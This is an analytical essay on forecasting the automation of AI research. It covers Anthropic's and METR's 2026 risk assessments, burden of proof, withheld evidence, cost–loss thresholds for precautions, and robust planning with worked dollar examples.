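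The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company's next report gave automated research a "low" rating, but with noticeably less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, even though it thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

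Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to this threshold. Under the current wording, which Cotra sets out, the threshold is met if Anthropic expects the pace of progress to double and AI is a plausible cause, even without proof that AI has already doubled it. A central estimate just below 2 in August was therefore not enough to show that Anthropic was below the threshold, because it also had to consider what its next models would do.

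On 10 November, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. Its filing to investors, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases the decision "on what we expect from future models" and not on what the company had seen from current ones. A day earlier, the company had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, because the documentation covers a single model, while the decision concerns where the company's research is heading.

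### Who has to show what

When evidence is inconclusive, who has to prove their case should depend on how the answer will be used. Someone who tells the public that AI has doubled the pace of progress should have to support the claim, because readers otherwise have no reason to believe it. A company that wants to keep developing a potentially dangerous system should have to show that the risk is low, because it holds the evidence and gains from continuing, while other people would suffer much of the harm. The same uncertain data can therefore be enough to require precautions even if they don't establish that the pace has doubled.

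A company with the burden of proof only has to show that the probability of the danger is below some stated level, using evidence that a well-informed outsider would accept. It can therefore meet the burden even though nobody can prove that a system will never do something. METR's February review applied roughly this standard and found the evidence insufficient, although METR thought the conclusion was correct.

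Withheld evidence makes it harder to decide how much weight to give plausible but unobserved outcomes. Brinsa quotes METR's view that Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

A gap in what a company publishes is more suspicious if the company would probably have published reassuring evidence. If a company would release such evidence half the time, silence is twice as likely from a company that has none as from one that has it, a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of bad news. But if the evidence would also help competitors, the company might release it only a tenth of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.1. Anthropic gave concern about helping competitors as the reason for its redactions. A reader who believes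 this should draw almost no conclusion from the redactions, in either direction.

She can still hold the company to its burden of proof, because a company that can't publish its evidence can show it to someone privately. Anthropic showed much of its evidence to METR. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the company for the full assessment. Sarma and colleagues argue that the people who make and check such forecasts should be independent of the organisations whose future they are predicting. They also want AI companies to track the automation of their research in standard formats, so that the companies can share the results if they later need to coordinate.

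### When a probability is high enough to act on

A decision-maker often doesn't need an exact probability. Suppose a precaution costs C, and would prevent a loss of L if the event happened. Without the precaution, she can expect to lose p × L on average, where p is the probability of the event. With it, she pays C. She should therefore act when:

p > C / L

Suppose a government could set up an inspection body for $200 million, and that the body would prevent $2 billion of damage if AI systems began developing their own successors. Under the cost–loss rule, the threshold for paying is 200/2,000, or 10%. A minister who believes the 42% forecast should pay, since she would avoid an expected loss of $840 million. A colleague who thinks the right figure is 15% should pay too. If the body cost $1.2 billion, the threshold would be 60% and neither should pay. Their disagreement affects the decision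 only when the threshold falls between their two estimates.

L covers only the damage that the precaution would prevent. If the event would cost $5 billion and inspections would avert 40% of that, L is $2 billion. Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers can accept identical forecasts and reach different conclusions. One reason is that people can put different values on the same damage. An official who worries about national security will use a larger L than an investor who mainly sees the benefits of faster progress.

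Waiting for better evidence also carries a risk. Suppose the inspection body takes a year to set up. Starting in January 2027 would be too late to protect that year but would protect 2028, while starting a year later would protect neither. Under the forecast that puts 20% on 2027 and 40% on 2028, the government would therefore delay spending $200 million by a year in exchange for a 40% chance of losing $2 billion, which is an expected loss of $800 million.

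The rule works badly when the possible loss is enormous. If L is the value of human civilisation, C/L is close to zero, and the rule seems to justify almost any expense on the basis of almost any story. Part of the answer is that C has to include everything the precaution puts at risk, such as medical research that a pause in AI would delay. Money spent on preventing one remote catastrophe also can't be spent on preventing another. And a tiny probability needs evidence just as a large one does. If the only reason for an estimate of 0.1% is that nobody has ruled the event out, a decision-maker has no basis for thinking that 0.1% is closer to the truth than a millionth of that.

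### Whether to use numbers at all

Some people object to the whole exercise because nobody measured the three weights behind the 42% or the 30% for the remainder. The result is therefore a guess based on other guesses, but readers may mistake it for a measurement. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to construct scenarios, and advise against optimising plans around a single estimate. They note that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. On this view, a government should look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well in every scenario worth taking seriously.

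Suppose an inspection system costs $600 million, and having none when AI starts developing its successors costs $2 billion. The government could instead pay $100 million for a small team now and $500 million to expand it at the first warning. If AI starts developing its successors in 2028, the expansion comes a little late and $300 million of damage still occurs. The table shows the total cost of each plan in millions of dollars.

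| Plan | Event in 2028 | Event in 2035 | Not before 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the full system now | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Wait, and build it when the event looks close | 2,000 | 600 | 0 |
| Small team now, expand on warning | 900 | 600 | 100 |

One way to choose without assigning probabilities is to compare each plan with the best plan for each scenario and see how much more it could cost. Building everything now could cost up to $600 million more than the best plan, waiting up to $1.4 billion more, and the small team up to $300 million more, so the small team is the most robust choice.

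Defenders of numerical probabilities reply that the planners still rely on probabilities without stating them. If the planners leave out the 2028 column, waiting is at least as good as every other plan in all the remaining scenarios, so they must judge whether 2028 is likely enough to include. Choosing the small team over the full system also depends on probabilities. The small team costs $300 million more if the event comes in 2028 and $500 million less if it doesn't come before 2050, so its expected cost is lower only if the early scenario is less than about 1.7 times as likely as the late one. A minister who gives the early scenario 60% and the late one 30% should build the full system.

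Using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem. Anthropic's August report calls some dangers "very unlikely", others "somewhat unlikely" and others "low". In 1951 the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia, a phrase they had all agreed on. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Numbers at least let people see that they disagree and later check how often the forecaster was right.

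The objection is strongest when a decision depends on more precision than anyone can defend. In the earlier example, the guess about the remainder could move the total from 36% to 56%. That whole range is above the inspection body's 10% threshold, so the guess doesn't affect its decision. If the threshold were 45%, the decision would depend on the guess, which is the weakest number in the calculation, and the government would do better with a robust plan that it can expand or reverse. Giving the range as well as the 42% lets readers see whether their own decision depends on the guess.

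A plan that starts small also needs a signal to expand. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. METR's estimate for recent models is about one working week, so one more doubling would bring them to two weeks. At the latest doubling time, that would happen around March 2027, though only with a 50% success rate and on tasks that are easy to check. The second signal may be closer, since METR assumed in its simple model that AI had already automated between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. A government that waits for either signal before expanding its team should first work out how long the expansion would take.
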